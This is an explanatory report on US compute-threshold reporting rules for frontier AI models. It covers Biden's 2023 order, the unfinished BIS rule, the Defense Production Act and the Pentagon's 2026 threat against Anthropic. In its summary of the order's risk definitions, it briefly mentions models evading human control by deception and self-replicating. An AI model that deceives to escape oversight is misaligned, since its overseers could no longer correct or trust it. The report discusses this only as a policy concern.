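# Compute-threshold reporting rules for frontier AI: what survives a change of administration

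## Orders, rules, statutes and pledges, and how each is undone

A compute-threshold reporting rule requires AI developers to give the government information about any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. President Joe Biden ordered such a rule on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the regulation to implement it. California, New York and the European Union have put similar thresholds into statutes, which a new president cannot revoke.

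### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Most of these are floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one multiplication or one addition. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) distinguish this total from a processor's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Their example is Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. They favour training compute as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training starts and because it tends to rise with a model's capabilities, though they call it an imperfect proxy for risk.

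For language models the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model processes in training. The 6 has a simple origin. To predict the next token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much, another 4. In models that route each token through only some of their parameters, N counts only the parameters in use.

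Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That amount of compute is above the 10^25 threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, but below the 10^26 threshold in the 2023 US executive order. Reaching it in ten weeks would take about 19,000 A100 chips running at top speed. In practice, chips run well below top speed, so a developer would need more.

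The method of counting compute matters when a model is near a threshold, and Heim and Koessler found no standard method. A recital in the EU AI Act includes the compute used for generating synthetic data and for fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model). Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run.

### Executive orders

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide for Congress, explains that neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the form. Presidents have nonetheless issued such orders since George Washington. Agencies must obey them because they work for the president, but an order can bind private companies only through a power the president already has over them.

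The Supreme Court settled where that power can come from in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April 1952, during the Korean War and a few hours before a national steel strike, President Harry Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself", and the Court found that Truman had neither source of authority. Two statutes did allow seizures, including the Defense Production Act of 1950, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions and called the Act's procedure too cumbersome for the crisis. The Court also refused to infer the power from the president's general role as chief executive or commander in chief.

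(The Defense Production Act comes back in this story. Biden's AI order rested its reporting duty on the same Act, though on its power to gather information and not on its power to seize.)

Later courts have relied less on Black's opinion than on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence. As Richards explains, Jackson argued that presidential power is strongest where Congress has authorised the action, uncertain where Congress has been silent, and weakest where the president acts against Congress's will. A president who wants AI developers to hand over information should therefore be able to cite a statute that authorises the demand.

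The statute an order relies on also has to grant the power the order uses. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 2026), the Supreme Court ruled against tariffs that Trump had imposed by executive order. The government conceded that a president has no inherent power to set tariffs in peacetime, so the Court had to decide whether the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 granted that power by letting the president "regulate" importation. Six justices held that it did not (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Three of them added that Congress must use clear language before a court will find that it delegated so large a power; the other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Biden's AI order had cited the same Act for a separate plan to make cloud companies report large training runs by foreign customers. The tariff ruling does not decide whether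 that plan was lawful, since the Act does list powers to investigate and regulate transactions involving foreign property.

When an order rests on a statute, agencies enforce it with the penalties the statute provides. Private parties usually cannot enforce it, because orders commonly end with a clause under which they create no rights enforceable in court.

Executive orders stay in force when a president leaves office, but Richards notes that a successor can normally revoke one immediately, without consulting Congress or the courts. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that makes agencies follow set procedures and lets courts review their decisions, does not apply directly to the president, so a president does not have to explain a revocation. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked Biden's AI order in a single line, item (ggg) of a long list. In the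 White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, Trump counted 78 orders and memoranda rescinded by Executive Order 14148. Eight weeks after signing it, he reported the AI order's revocation to the Speaker of the House in a letter, the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

Successive presidents sometimes revoke and reinstate the same order. In 1992 George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to post a notice telling workers that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the requirement in 1993, George W. Bush reinstated it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. Congress can end such reversals by writing an order into statute. It can also cancel an order that rests on a statutory power, but a president who supports the order will veto the attempt, and one study that Richards cites suggests that Congress has modified fewer than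 4% of all executive orders.

### Proposed and final rules

A president who wants a duty to last longer can have an agency write it into a regulation, if Congress has given the agency that power. Under the usual notice-and-comment process, the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers them and issues a final rule. A proposed rule binds nobody, and a new administration can withdraw it or leave it unfinished. Incoming presidents routinely freeze pending rules on their first day. Anyone who objects can argue only that the agency failed to act, and courts rarely order an agency to regulate.

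A final rule has the force of law. It binds the agency and everyone else it covers, and the agency can seek the penalties in the statute that authorizes it. The president cannot cancel it by order. To repeal it, the agency has to run notice and comment again and defend its reasons if somebody sues.

The standard for good enough reasons comes from a dispute about airbags. In 1977 the Transportation Department required carmakers to fit new cars with airbags or automatic seatbelts. In 1981, under a new president, its road-safety agency rescinded the requirement, and insurance companies sued. The agency had explained that carmakers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars and that owners could permanently detach most of those belts, so the industry might spend $1 billion for very little safety.

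Justice Byron White wrote for the Supreme Court in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983) that an agency rescinding a rule must give "a reasoned analysis for the change". He rejected the carmakers' association's argument that courts should review a repeal as leniently as a decision never to make a rule, because a repeal reverses the agency's own earlier judgment. A repeal normally fails if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, contradicted the evidence, or gave an explanation too implausible to pass as a difference of opinion. Judges may not supply better reasons on the agency's behalf. The road-safety agency failed partly because it had never considered requiring airbags alone.

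Four justices dissented in part, in an opinion by William Rehnquist that Pierce (2026) discusses. Rehnquist thought a change of administration was a perfectly reasonable basis for an agency to reassess the costs and benefits of its rules. McKarcher (2008) points out in *Restoring Reason* that the majority did not accept new political views as sufficient justification. An election may well prompt an agency to reopen a rule, but the agency must still find reasons in the evidence and the statute.

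In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court said that an agency changing its policy must acknowledge the change, stay within the statute and give good reasons, but need not prove the new policy better than the old one. It must explain more fully if the new policy contradicts its own earlier findings of fact or if people have come to rely on the old policy. In *Encino Motorcars* (2016), the Court reaffirmed that agencies may change policy as long as they explain the change, and said that a change without even a minimal explanation has no legal force.

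Meeting this requirement can take most of a presidential term. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security moved to end DACA, a programme that shielded from deportation people who had come to the country illegally as children. The programme rested on a 2012 memorandum and had never gone through notice and comment. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California*, decided in June 2020, the Court agreed that the department could end DACA but set the decision aside because officials had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while dropping the benefits that came with it, or weighed how far people had come to rely on the programme. The administration left office seven months later with DACA still running.

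A compute reporting rule would probably get less protection from these cases. DACA recipients had built lives around the programme, whereas a developer that has been filing reports loses little when the duty ends. A challenger would do better to argue that the agency ignored obvious alternatives to repeal, such as a higher threshold or a shorter form. But a federal court will hear the case only if the repeal harms the plaintiff. The plaintiffs in *State Farm* included insurers, who had accident claims to pay. If reports go to the government in confidence, it is hard to say who could sue, because the developers are glad to be rid of the work and the public never saw the reports.

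The APA also lets an agency skip notice and comment for "good cause", for statements of policy or interpretation, and for military or foreign affairs functions. Regulations under the Defense Production Act follow a separate procedure in Title 50 of the U.S. Code. They are exempt from sections 551 to 559 of the APA, but the agency must still publish them, allow at least 30 days for comment and answer the comments in writing. It may issue a temporary regulation without waiting if circumstances are urgent and compelling. The statute doesn't mention repeal, but an agency would ordinarily issue a repeal as a regulation, and then the same steps would apply. The *State Farm* test probably applies too, because it comes from section 706 of the APA, which is not among the exempted sections.

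### The Congressional Review Act

Congress can cancel a recent rule much faster than an agency can. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, agencies must send each final rule to both chambers, which then have about 60 working days to use a special procedure against it. A simple majority in each chamber can pass a resolution of disapproval, and senators cannot filibuster it, so ending debate does not require the usual 60 of 100 votes. Once the president signs the resolution, the rule is void, and the agency may not issue another in "substantially the same" form unless a later statute permits it. Congress need not give reasons, and the Act bars courts from reviewing what it does under this procedure.

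Presidents seldom sign resolutions cancelling their own agencies' rules, so the Congressional Review Act matters mostly just after the White House changes party. If Congress adjourns before its review period for a rule ends, the next Congress gets a new one, which exposes rules issued from roughly August of an election year onwards. Congress used the Act successfully only once before 2017, against a rule on workplace ergonomics, then cancelled sixteen rules in 2017 and 2018. The Commerce Department proposed its AI reporting rule in September 2024. If it had finalized the rule before January, the new Congress could have cancelled it by simple majority and blocked any close copy. That might have made the reporting duty harder to revive than leaving the proposal unfinished did.

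### Statutes

A federal statute needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Agencies and courts enforce it against everyone it covers, and some statutes also let state officials or private parties sue. To repeal it, a new administration must get another statute through Congress, which usually takes 60 votes in the Senate. Otherwise a statute ends only if a court strikes it down or if it has a sunset clause and Congress doesn't renew it by the set date. An administration can decline to enforce a statute, but it remains law and the next administration can enforce it.

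These protections cover only what the statute requires. The Defense Production Act allows a president to collect information from industry but does not require anyone to collect it from AI developers. The reporting duty that rested on the Act was therefore undermined in January 2025, even though the Act itself did not change. If a statute had required developers to report, only Congress could have repealed that requirement.

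A president has even less power over state statutes. The state legislature can repeal them, a court can strike them down, or Congress can preempt them, meaning override them with federal law. An executive order cannot preempt a state statute unless it draws on a power that Congress has granted. The EU can change its AI Act only through its own legislative process, in which an American administration can lobby but not vote.

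### Voluntary commitments

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to do something that no law requires, such as testing a model before release or sharing the results with the government. It binds the company only as far as the company cares about its reputation. A company that breaks a promise while claiming to keep it may be sued for deceiving customers or investors, but openly dropping the promise deceives nobody. A new administration has nothing to repeal. It can stop asking for the promise, or make clear that it no longer cares, and leave the company to decide. The company can also withdraw while the government that asked for the promise is still in office.

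### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | What a new administration must do to end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | Federal agencies; companies only through a power under the Constitution or a statute | Agencies, using the penalties in the underlying statute | Sign a new order |
| Proposed rule | A federal agency | Nobody | Nobody | Withdraw it or leave it unfinished |
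| Final rule | A federal agency with power from Congress | Everyone whom the rule covers, and the agency itself | The agency and the courts | Repeal it through notice and comment, with reasons that hold up in court; for a recent rule, win a simple majority in both chambers and sign the resolution |
| Federal statute | Congress and the president, or Congress alone over a veto | Everyone whom the statute covers | Agencies and courts; sometimes states or private parties | Get a new statute through Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate |
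| State statute | A state legislature and governor | Everyone whom the statute covers | Usually the state's attorney general | Persuade Congress to preempt it, or a court to strike it down |
| Voluntary commitment | A company | Nobody in law | Nobody directly; customers, investors and the press can apply pressure | Nothing; the company can drop it at any time |

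## The reporting rule of 2023 and 2024, from order to proposed regulation

Biden's AI order, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), covered subjects from housing to drug development, but only section 4.2 called for companies to report on the models they were training. That section gave Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo 90 days to impose the requirement, using the information-gathering power in the Defense Production Act.

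### Section 4.2 of the order

The duty applied to companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data without human labels), with at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. They also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that they did. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control by deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards to keep users away from its dangerous abilities.

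That definition depends on what the finished model can do, so nobody can apply it with confidence before training. Biden therefore told the Secretary to set, and regularly update, the technical conditions under which models and computing clusters fell under the duty, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until she set them, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Models trained on DNA or protein sequences are usually far smaller than language models, so the general threshold would not have covered them.

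The interim test for clusters covered machines in a single data centre, joined by links of more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second for AI training. The two general thresholds fit together. Running at top speed, such a cluster would reach the model threshold in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

At a third of top speed it would take about five weeks. Building the cluster from A100 chips would take roughly 320,000 of them.

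Developers had to tell the government about their current and planned training, and about the physical and cyber security protecting it. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters) and how they protected those weights. They had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and what they had done in response. Owners of large clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

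The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on red-teaming. In the meantime, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four risks: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run these tests, so a company that ran none had no results to report. The section also did not give the government any power to delay a training run.

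The order also left open whether fine-tuning counted toward the threshold, as Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) point out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. They would have counted it once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, because a developer could otherwise stop the main run just below the threshold and improve the model afterwards.

### The January 2024 survey

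BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls and industrial surveys, sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. BIS already had regulations for surveying industries that matter to national defence, so it didn't need to write a new rule first.

Raimondo announced the survey the same day. She said that companies now had to tell the department about each new large language model they trained and hand over their safety data. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) of 29 January, Commerce had used the Defense Production Act to "compel" reports from the developers of the most powerful systems. Researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who were tracking each of the order's instructions, marked this one only as "in progress". They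 had found public statements that the survey existed but few details, and Commerce had not named the companies that had to answer.

BIS's questions can be partly inferred from a later complaint by the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024). They evidently covered companies' internal safety procedures as well as the size of their training runs. SIIA asked BIS to let companies give more open-ended answers and objected to a focus on "pausing" development or deployment. It said outside evaluators were not usually in a position to declare a model fit for release, and warned that the performance benchmarks BIS was collecting would soon be out of date.

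Biden had asked for information "on an ongoing basis", which one survey could not provide. BIS later called the survey a pilot in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the press release that introduced the proposed permanent replacement.

### The September 2024 proposal

BIS published the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024, more than ten months after Biden signed the order, and gave the public until 11 October to comment. The rule would have added section 702.7 to the bureau's survey regulations and replaced the one-off survey with a quarterly one.

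The proposed rule covered American citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. Universities and research centres counted as companies. Anyone covered would have had to notify BIS if they carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The trigger no longer depended on whether the model qualified as a dual-use foundation model, so a developer could not have avoided notifying BIS by arguing that its model was harmless.

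Notifications would have been due by email on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. A developer planning to start a large run on 1 November, for example, would have reported it by 15 July, because that notice covered plans up to the following 15 January. BIS would then have sent detailed questions on the subjects in Biden's order, and the developer would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to correct an incomplete notice or incomplete answers. It would have had seven days to respond to any clarifying questions, though it could have asked for more time to do so.

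The government would therefore have had three to six months' warning of runs planned well ahead. But a developer that decided on a run in late July and started it in August would not have had to report it until 15 October. After any notification, a developer with nothing new to report would have had to confirm that each quarter for seven quarters. Arnold & Porter (2024), a law firm, warned clients that people who failed to report could be compelled to do so or criminally prosecuted.

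BIS kept the main compute threshold and changed the test for clusters:

| What the threshold measured | Interim threshold, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, general models | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Training compute, mainly biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Location of a cluster's machines | A single data centre | No such condition |
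| Speed of the links between them | More than 100 gigabits per second | More than 300 gigabits per second |
| A cluster's theoretical capacity | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |

Dropping the single-site condition brought in clusters spread over several buildings, while the faster link requirement excluded some older clusters. "Without sparsity" refers to a chip's ordinary speed rather than the higher speed chipmakers often advertise, which their chips reach only when they can skip zeros in the calculation. BIS also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, the same convention used in the estimate C ≈ 6ND.

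The proposal also partly settled the question of fine-tuning. BIS defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and named fine-tuning as an example. But the threshold applied to a "training run", and BIS did not say whether a main run and later fine-tuning counted as one run or two.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that the survey would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. It expected the number to grow as the technology advanced, though it said that raising the thresholds might limit the growth. BIS never finished the rule, so the interim thresholds of 2023 were still in effect when Trump revoked the order.

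### The public comments

The main trade associations wanted less reporting rather than none. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) and SIIA asked for reports once or twice a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024), wanted them only once a year. CCIA also asked for 60 days to answer questions and for permission simply to confirm that a cluster already on file was still running.

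All three argued that BIS had underestimated the work. They divided BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours among 15 companies to get about 333 hours each, and said that, in their members' experience, the work would take far longer. The Chamber listed the people a company would need to consult, including the engineers running the computers, red-teamers, sales forecasters and lawyers.

The figure of 333 hours per company is a minimum, although the Chamber called it the maximum that BIS expected. It is based on 15 companies, the bureau's highest estimate, and the same total spread over five would be 1,000 hours each. Even ten times the 333 hours would occupy fewer than two full-time employees. That is a small cost for a company able to train a model with 10^26 operations, although SIIA worried about start-ups that might later reach the threshold.

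The objections about security were stronger. BIS proposed to collect details of the country's most valuable AI models by email, including how developers protected them. SIIA pointed out that encrypting an attachment does little good if the password is emailed to the same inbox and someone breaks into that inbox. It suggested a secure portal like the one the government's cybersecurity agency uses for software suppliers. The associations also wanted an assurance that nobody could obtain the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. BIS had already promised to treat the reports as confidential under the Defense Production Act, which prohibits publication unless the president finds that secrecy would harm the national defence.

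CCIA and SIIA also asked for a standard way to count compute and recommended the principles of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made the more basic criticism that compute thresholds could miss high-performing models while burdening open-source projects. The first point was plainly right in 2024, when BIS itself thought its threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". For the same reason, the burden on open-source projects was still hypothetical.

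AI safety groups supported the rule and mostly wanted it to go further. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) thought the information might prove crucial to understanding AI development and to being able to halt it if it became dangerous, whereas BIS had justified the rule chiefly by the military's need for reliable AI. The Center for AI Policy praised the reporting process as well designed in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models*.

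The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for* (Chaudhry, 2024) called for fuller quarterly reports on red-teaming, a registry of chips and a confidential channel for employees of AI companies to report concerns. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) also wanted a voluntary reporting route for employees and outsiders. Its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* asked BIS to require extra reports between the quarterly dates, because a sudden breakthrough might otherwise go unreported for months.

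That last proposal conflicted with what the trade associations wanted. If developers reported only once a year, even with a six-month look-ahead, they could plan, train and release a model between two reports. An annual report plus a short notice before each large training run might have been a compromise, but the groups on either side had little reason to propose it.

### What the government received

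The White House gave its fullest public account of the reports in its *Fact Sheet* (2024), published on 30 October 2024, a year after Biden signed the order. It said that companies had told Commerce about their red-team test results, their plans to train powerful models and the large clusters they owned. It did not name the companies, say how many had reported or give examples of what officials had learned or done as a result. Confidentiality explains the missing names, but not why the government never published a count of the reports, which would have let outsiders judge whether the system worked.

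Pistillo and Villalobos checked a database kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation, on 30 December 2024 and found no model that had crossed 10^26 operations, though about 20 appeared to exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25. Some developer may have had a run above 10^26 under way by the time Trump revoked the order three weeks later, since a public database cannot include models that companies have not disclosed.

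The red-team results that Commerce received must therefore have come from models below the threshold or from models unknown to the public. The first seems more likely, because BIS had surveyed companies that were developing or planning "potential" dual-use models, and it could have learned little about safety testing by asking only about models that did not yet exist. In the first year of reporting, the 10^26 threshold therefore probably mattered less than BIS's judgment about which companies to survey.

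BIS did not issue a final rule in the 101 days between the close of the comment period and the change of president, so the new administration had no final rule to repeal. In February 2026, a tracker of Federal Register documents still listed BIS's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as a proposed rule, with no final version.

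### If the rule had been final

If BIS had published a final rule in December 2024, section 702.7 would have remained in the Code of Federal Regulations even after Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day. In the proposal, BIS based its authority not only on that order but also on the Defense Production Act and a 2012 order that delegates the president's powers under the Act to Commerce. The revocation affected neither the Act nor the 2012 order.

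Congress offered the quickest way to remove the rule completely. BIS did not propose the rule until September 2024, so the next Congress was certain to have the power to cancel any final version under the Congressional Review Act. Republicans held both chambers in 2025.

BIS could instead have repealed the rule itself, through the comment procedure for Defense Production Act regulations. It would have had to address its earlier statement that advances in AI "require BIS to conduct an ongoing assessment of the AI industry". Trade associations had also asked in their comments for annual or twice-yearly reports, an alternative to repeal that BIS could hardly have ignored after *State Farm*. BIS could probably have written an adequate explanation, perhaps that voluntary testing agreements gave the government the same information at less cost. A court might never have reviewed that explanation,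 because hardly anyone would have been in a position to sue.

A third option was to issue an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the agency has finished considering comments. The administration did this with another of the bureau's AI rules, the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. The rule restricted exports of advanced chips and, as the law firm Jenner & Block explains in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, of the weights of models above a compute threshold.

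On 13 May 2025, Commerce announced in a press release that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. BIS did not send a final rule for the rescission to the White House for review until 26 February 2026, and it withdrew the rule on 13 March, as Chemical Facility Security News reported in *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Commerce had earlier described the planned rule as a partial rescission of the Diffusion Rule, with a simpler framework to follow.

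Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the press release counted as a rule. GAO concluded that it did in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of 12 May. Commerce had in effect suspended the Diffusion Rule by telling its staff not to enforce it against anyone, so it should have submitted that move to Congress. The planned rescission did not count as a rule, because Commerce had not yet carried it out. Pillsbury, a law firm, advised exporters that the Diffusion Rule therefore remained legally in force a year after Commerce had stopped enforcing it. It noted that the government has five years to bring a case for violations, so a company that ignored the rule was taking some risk.

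This is the best evidence of what would have happened to a finished reporting rule, but the reporting rule would have depended more on BIS. Exporters can obey the Diffusion Rule even if Commerce isn't monitoring them. Under the reporting rule, developers would have sent only a short notification on their own initiative and given the details in reply to BIS's questions. BIS could have reduced the system to those notifications by not sending any questions. That would have violated its own regulation, which said that developers "will receive questions", but outsiders might not have noticed because the correspondence was confidential.

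A final rule, even an unenforced one, would have let BIS resume sending questions at the next quarterly date under a later administration, unless Congress had cancelled the rule. Without one, a president who wanted reports could order another one-off survey, which took BIS less than 90 days in 2024. To restore a standing duty to report by regulation, BIS would have to start again with a new proposal.

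## The Defense Production Act as the legal basis for reporting

The U.S. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began. Lawmakers modelled it on the War Powers Acts of the Second World War (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*). Its seven titles gave the president economic powers, including wage and price controls. Four ended in 1953. The three that remain cover priority contracts (Title I), loans and purchases to expand production (Title III) and general provisions (Title VII). Biden's reporting requirement rested on section 705, in Title VII.

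### The power to obtain information

Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The president can require anyone to file reports, keep records, testify under oath or open premises for inspection, to the extent the president finds this "necessary or appropriate" to administer or enforce the Act. The section expressly covers studies of how well American industry could support the national defence. The Act defines national defence broadly, to include military and energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure.

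Before using the power, the president must issue regulations that require officials to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before they begin it and to make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. BIS has had such regulations for its surveys since 2015, so it needed a new rule only to make answering its questions a standing duty for AI developers.

The condition about existing data could cause more trouble now than it did in 2024. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, so a company might argue that Commerce already has the data it is asking for. Commerce could answer that it has only what the developers chose to share.

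If a company defies a subpoena, a federal court can order it to comply and punish it for contempt if it still refuses. Wilfully failing to file a required report is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. General sentencing law lets a court fine an organisation up to $200,000 for an offence of that grade. Both fines are small for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, but the prison term would presumably deter its executives more.

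The Act gives some protection to companies that report. Its confidentiality rule covers anything a company asks officials to keep secret, and an official who wilfully breaks it faces the same maximum penalties as a company that wilfully fails to report. Under section 707, nobody is liable for damages for complying with a rule or order under the Act, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. A developer whose contracts forbade it to share details of a data centre could therefore report them with little fear of a lawsuit.

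### Title I and the threat against Anthropic

Title I gives the president a much more forceful power. Under section 101, the government can make a company accept a contract and perform it ahead of other work. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration both used the Act during the COVID-19 pandemic, including to prioritize vaccine contracts.

| | Section 705 | Section 101 |
|---|---|---|
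| What the government can demand | Reports, records, testimony and inspections | Acceptance of a contract and priority for it; allocation of materials, services and facilities |
| Permitted purpose | Administering or enforcing the Act, including studies of industry | Promoting the national defence |
| Rules needed first | Regulations ensuring that officials define each inquiry and lack existing data | Final rules on standards and procedures, made through ordinary notice and comment |
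| Maximum penalty for a wilful violation, under the Act itself | $10,000, a year in prison, or both | The same |

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a few days to agree or be either compelled under the Act or designated a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that endanger military systems.

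Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential. Hegseth chose the designation. Anthropic's lawsuits have been about the designation, so no court has decided whether the Act would have allowed him to carry out the other threat.

Hegseth would probably have needed Title I, and it is not clear that Title I covers what the Pentagon wanted. It clearly lets the government have its orders filled first for a product that a company already sells, but the Pentagon wanted Claude without Anthropic's restrictions. Commerce's regulations normally let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage limits were regular terms,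 and that a model retrained to ignore them would be a new product. But the same regulations let Commerce direct otherwise, and the statute mentions neither exception.

Biden used the Act to learn how developers kept their models safe. Less than three years later, the Pentagon threatened to use it to override a developer's own limits. The two powers are legally separate, but information collected under one can help officials use the other, because section 705 lets the president collect whatever information he finds appropriate for administering the Act as a whole. The Pentagon could learn a good deal about what it might want to order from a quarterly report on a company's models and computing clusters. The confidentiality clause restricts publication and disclosure, but not how officials who hold the information may use it.

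### The case for recurring reports

No court ruled on whether section 705 could support Biden's requirement. No developer sued over the 2024 survey, and BIS never finished the rule. The answer has to come from the text of the Act and cases about other laws.

The Act's wording naturally fits a continuing duty to report. Congress allowed the president to "require such reports and the keeping of such records" as the Act's administration calls for. In the Act's statement of policy, Congress also says that agencies responsible for defence acquisition should "continuously assess" what domestic industry can produce. A survey every few years would do that poorly when a new generation of AI models appears every few months.

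Courts are also used to agencies demanding reports. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld a Federal Trade Commission order requiring salt producers to file reports showing how they were complying with an earlier decree. The Court asked only whether the inquiry was within the agency's authority, whether the demand was too vague, and whether the information was reasonably relevant. Questions about training compute and cybersecurity would easily pass the last two tests, so the dispute would be about the agency's authority.

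### Objections and replies

Congress wrote the Act to ensure that industry could supply the country's defence. Biden used it to find out whether AI models might help someone build a biological weapon or escape human control, which sounds more like product safety. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence to subsidise industries they favour. A challenger could say that Biden also stretched it to require reporting.

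BIS answered that the armed forces needed to know whether they could rely on advanced AI. For at least some of the questions, there is a better answer in the Act's statement of policy, under which officials should use the Act's powers to "reduce the vulnerability of the United States to terrorist attacks". Test results on biological weapons and software vulnerabilities fit that purpose well, and so does information about who could steal a model. Results on self-replication are harder to fit in. The Act does mention "man-caused disasters", but in a finding about whether industry could supply what the country needs to respond to them, which is a different question from whether a product might cause one.

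The Pentagon has since strengthened the case for reporting by threatening to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. That threat is hard to justify unless frontier AI is part of the defence industrial base.

A quarterly report with no end date looks more like supervision than like the studies BIS has traditionally conducted under section 705, which examine an industry at a particular time. Thea Rozman Kendler, then BIS's assistant secretary for export administration, described a wide range of these surveys to Congress, according to a summary of her testimony by SIFMA, a securities-industry association.

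The Act does have one precedent for regular reporting, and it also uses a threshold. When an American company sells weapons abroad, the buyer often demands something in return, such as work for local factories. Since the 1990s, companies have had to report these "offset" agreements to Commerce every year if they are worth more than $5 million. But the offset reports have their own section of the Act, so a challenger would reply that Congress writes a specific provision when it wants annual reports. Section 705 is still worded broadly enough that BIS probably has the better argument. BIS could improve its chances by tying each round of questions to a published study and setting a date to review whether it still needed the answers.

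In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency claiming a power of vast economic and political significance to point to "clear congressional authorization". Congress has argued for years about how to regulate frontier AI, and a challenger would argue that a president can't settle that debate with the Defense Production Act, a statute from the Korean War.

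The major questions doctrine fits badly here because the power to require reports is so small. The Court has used the doctrine against a plan to cancel about $430 billion of student debt and a vaccinate-or-test rule for 84 million workers. BIS's rule would only have made a small number of large companies answer questions, without stopping any of them from training or selling a model. The objection would have been much stronger if officials had used the answers to delay releases, but section 705 gives them no power to do that.

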